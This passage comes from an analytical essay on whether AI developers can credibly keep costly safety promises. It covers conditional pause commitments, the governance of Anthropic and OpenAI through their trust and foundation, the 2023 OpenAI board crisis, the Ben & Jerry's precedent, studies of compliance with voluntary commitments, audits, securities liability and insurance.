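A developer can avoid the $31 billion loss by promising to delay only if its rival does. This promise can also remove the temptation to cheat, if the developer can see that the rival is about to release its model and respond in time to keep its customers. Developers would therefore need a way to check on each other, which is difficult because they train their models in private.

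Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic recalls employees repeatedly telling him that the original 2023 policy, with its commitment to pause, bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, and the promise probably seemed easy to make because the models that would trigger it were still some way off. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that when the company dropped that commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that promising to stop alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

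Anthropic's six-week delay in November is consistent with the calculation, even though it did not depend on what rivals did. The delay was short enough to cost only around 1% of the company's value, and Anthropic could hope to keep its customers.

A promise that depends on rivals doing the same becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows. If a developer will delay only when all eight of its main competitors do, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the delay happens 17% of the time. Investors should then expect the promise to cost little, and the share price should barely move when the company announces it.

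### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for customers, staff and public approval. By the table's figures, those rewards must outweigh the $32 billion a developer can gain by going ahead alone.

There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety frameworks. OpenAI published one within three months of Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But a framework is easy to publish, and OpenAI was probably already working on one. The demanding part of Anthropic's policy was its promise to pause, and four leading developers have since weakened or dropped such commitments.

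SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation at Anthropic's listing would show that the market prefers safety to speed. It also predicted that analysts might call Anthropic too slow if OpenAI released a stronger model first. The valuation was high, but a rival could conclude from it only that a company with a reputation for safety can raise a lot of money, not that the reputation helped.

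The race to the top therefore seems to work for practices that cost little and that customers can see. A developer could still spread expensive practices by persuading governments to require them of everyone, including rivals that see no commercial reason to adopt them.

### Legal protection from shareholders

A company's leaders may want to keep a promise that lowers the company's value, and some legal structures protect them if shareholders object. Public benefit status lets directors do this but hardly obliges them to. Under Delaware law, a decision balancing shareholders' interests against the public purpose stands if the directors are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Members of the public cannot sue if directors neglect the public purpose. In a listed company, shareholders with $2 million of shares can sue,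 but the court would apply the same lenient test.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added a separate body to guard the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compared the two arrangements in May, before Anthropic's listing. The table combines that comparison with the changes in the prospectus.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
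| Directors it chooses | A majority | All |
| Power to stop a release | No veto of its own in law | Veto through its safety committee |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | Profit, the public and the mission | The mission only |
| Financial stake | None | 26% of the company |
| Who can overrule it | Founders and employees together | No shareholder group on safety matters |

OpenAI's protections are stronger on paper. Its charter forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on these powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

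Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the oversight. The committee's chair must come from outside the company's board, but otherwise the Foundation's directors are mostly checking themselves. They also have a reason to want profits, because the Foundation can give away more money if its shares rise in value.

Anthropic's scaling policy gives the trust a part in approving some risk assessments, but the company can rewrite that policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

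The seven founders now have more power than the trust over most shareholder votes. Their holding company owns one share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. The share elects every director the trust does not choose, and issuing new shares cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside pressure.

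The founders still lose money if the price falls, but not much relative to their wealth. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $25.5 billion at the closing price on 30 November, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. A delay that cost 1% of the company's value would cost a founder about $255 million, about $50 million of it from the shares he or she plans to keep. Because their votes are secure, the founders can afford to keep an expensive promise, but they can just as easily drop one that public shareholders would like them to keep.

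Investors do not seem to have demanded much in return for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But high returns would also follow if investors had disliked founder control and paid too little at listing. It may also be that only the most sought-after companies can impose such terms.

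Before Anthropic's listing, analysts treated its governance as relevant to its valuation. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored governance 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus appeared, the widest range of any item it scored. The uncertainty was about who would control the company, not what they would do about safety.

### When guardians make things worse

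Fried and Reiter warn that a company's guardians, if they answer to nobody, may do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company. Critics usually expect the opposite, that guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board, which chose its own successors, could overrule the company to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades, the two sides settled disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

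The damage to Unilever's investors is less certain than it looks. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months. But Unilever also warned that week that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 on news of its unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business. American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, under 1% of a company worth more than $100 billion. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, a sale of that size should barely affect the price.

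OpenAI's board crisis is closer to the decision an AI developer would face. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. OpenAI had told investors it would be wise to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, according to press reports at least partly because of concern that he was commercialising products too hastily. When an executive objected that the directors could not let the company die, one director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

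Investors had no legal means to reverse the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Microsoft, which held 49% of the operating company, learned of it minutes beforehand. But Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. On 22 November the board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the directors who had opposed him left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two leaders with a reputation for caution, later left to start rival companies.

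Staff can therefore defeat a safety decision even when shareholders cannot. Many staff hold shares, and they can take their knowledge to a competitor. In the break-even calculation, staff goodwill was a reason to keep a promise, but it becomes a reason to drop one if staff disagree with the guardians. A board that wanted to hold back a model would need to persuade its researchers before announcing the decision.

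Investors later got part of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter note that SoftBank appears to have made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its limit on investors' profits. OpenAI removed the limit, but its original plan to end the non-profit's control failed after talks with the attorneys general. By mid-2026 OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion, so the Foundation's veto has not deterred investors.

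Fried and Reiter approve of the "kill switch" that Anthropic had when they wrote, which let a large majority of shareholders change the trust without its consent. They expect it to deter guardians from unreasonable decisions, and they think shareholders would hesitate to use it when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, calls the arrangement a "modest experiment" and explains that the required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful.

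Others draw the opposite lesson. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the trust may not protect anything if shareholders can overrule it. Since the listing, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so outside investors have lost influence but the trust is no safer. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left OpenAI, concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves, because they believed the board could not withstand the pressure to make a profit.

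The evidence is too thin to settle the argument. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had such guardians, and only two of those have had a crisis. Ben & Jerry's dispute was not about product safety. Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may also have dismissed Altman for personal reasons, and the directors barely explained themselves to staff. It's not clear that OpenAI would be safer today if they had never tried to remove him. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

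Even a well-run guardian would protect the public only if enough companies had one. Fried and Reiter expect developers without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that companies with guardians give up. A guardian can make its own company accept the $31 billion loss in the two-developer example, but it cannot stop the rival from gaining $32 billion.

### Telling kept promises from empty ones

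Investors cannot reward a company for keeping its promises if they cannot tell kept promises from empty ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the public documents of the 16 companies that signed in 2023 or 2024. A company got a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

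The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies may keep security measures secret for good reasons, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But investors have the same public documents as the researchers, so they cannot tell a secretive company that protects its models from one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments suited to each company's business, and a public report after about six months on what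 the company has done.

Published test results would help investors more if every developer had to use the same tests. Each company currently decides which tests to run and how to describe them, so a developer that looks harder for problems may report more of them than a careless one. An investor who compared the raw numbers would then reward the wrong company.

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These audits could produce more comparable evidence, depending on what the auditors check and publish. A company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

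A credible audit would raise some developers' share prices and lower others'. In the basic case, investors who became certain that the company would keep its promise should pay more for the shares, because the promise is profitable. In the case with the faster rival, they should pay less. Consistent with this, share prices fell more after climate targets when the company had paid an outside firm to check its emissions. Developers whose promises are profitable therefore have a reason to invite strict auditors, and the others have a reason to avoid them. If audits stay voluntary, investors can treat a developer's refusal of a strict one as some evidence that its promise is unprofitable.

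Securities law punishes some false claims about safety. In the United States, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. For later statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The State of AI points out that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk to stand out from its rivals, with few consequences, but that it is legally liable for what it says about risks in a prospectus.

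Penalties for misleading investors about safety can be small compared with the harm. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Its shares had lost roughly $25 billion in the two trading days after the second crash. Shareholder lawsuits can cost more, but they compensate investors for a fall in the share price, not the victims of an accident.

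Liability also affects which promises companies make. Courts usually treat vague statements of good intentions as too general to mislead anyone, so a company's lawyers will prefer "we would strongly consider a pause" to "we will pause". A claim such as "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" is more useful to investors because it is already true or false when the company makes it.

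Insurance could put a price on safeguards. An insurer that covered the first $1 billion of the developer's losses would expect to pay out $20 million a year if the chance of an accident were 2%, and $15 million if it were 1.5%. If the insurer offered a discount of about $5 million after inspecting the safeguards, investors would know that someone with money at stake believed they worked. But premiums would reflect only smaller accidents, since a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay.

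American law handles a similar problem with nuclear power by making all plant owners contribute to a common fund if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its insurance covers. This gives each owner a financial reason to watch the others' safety. A similar fund for AI would charge careful developers for a careless rival's accident, which would give them a reason to press that rival to keep its safety commitments.
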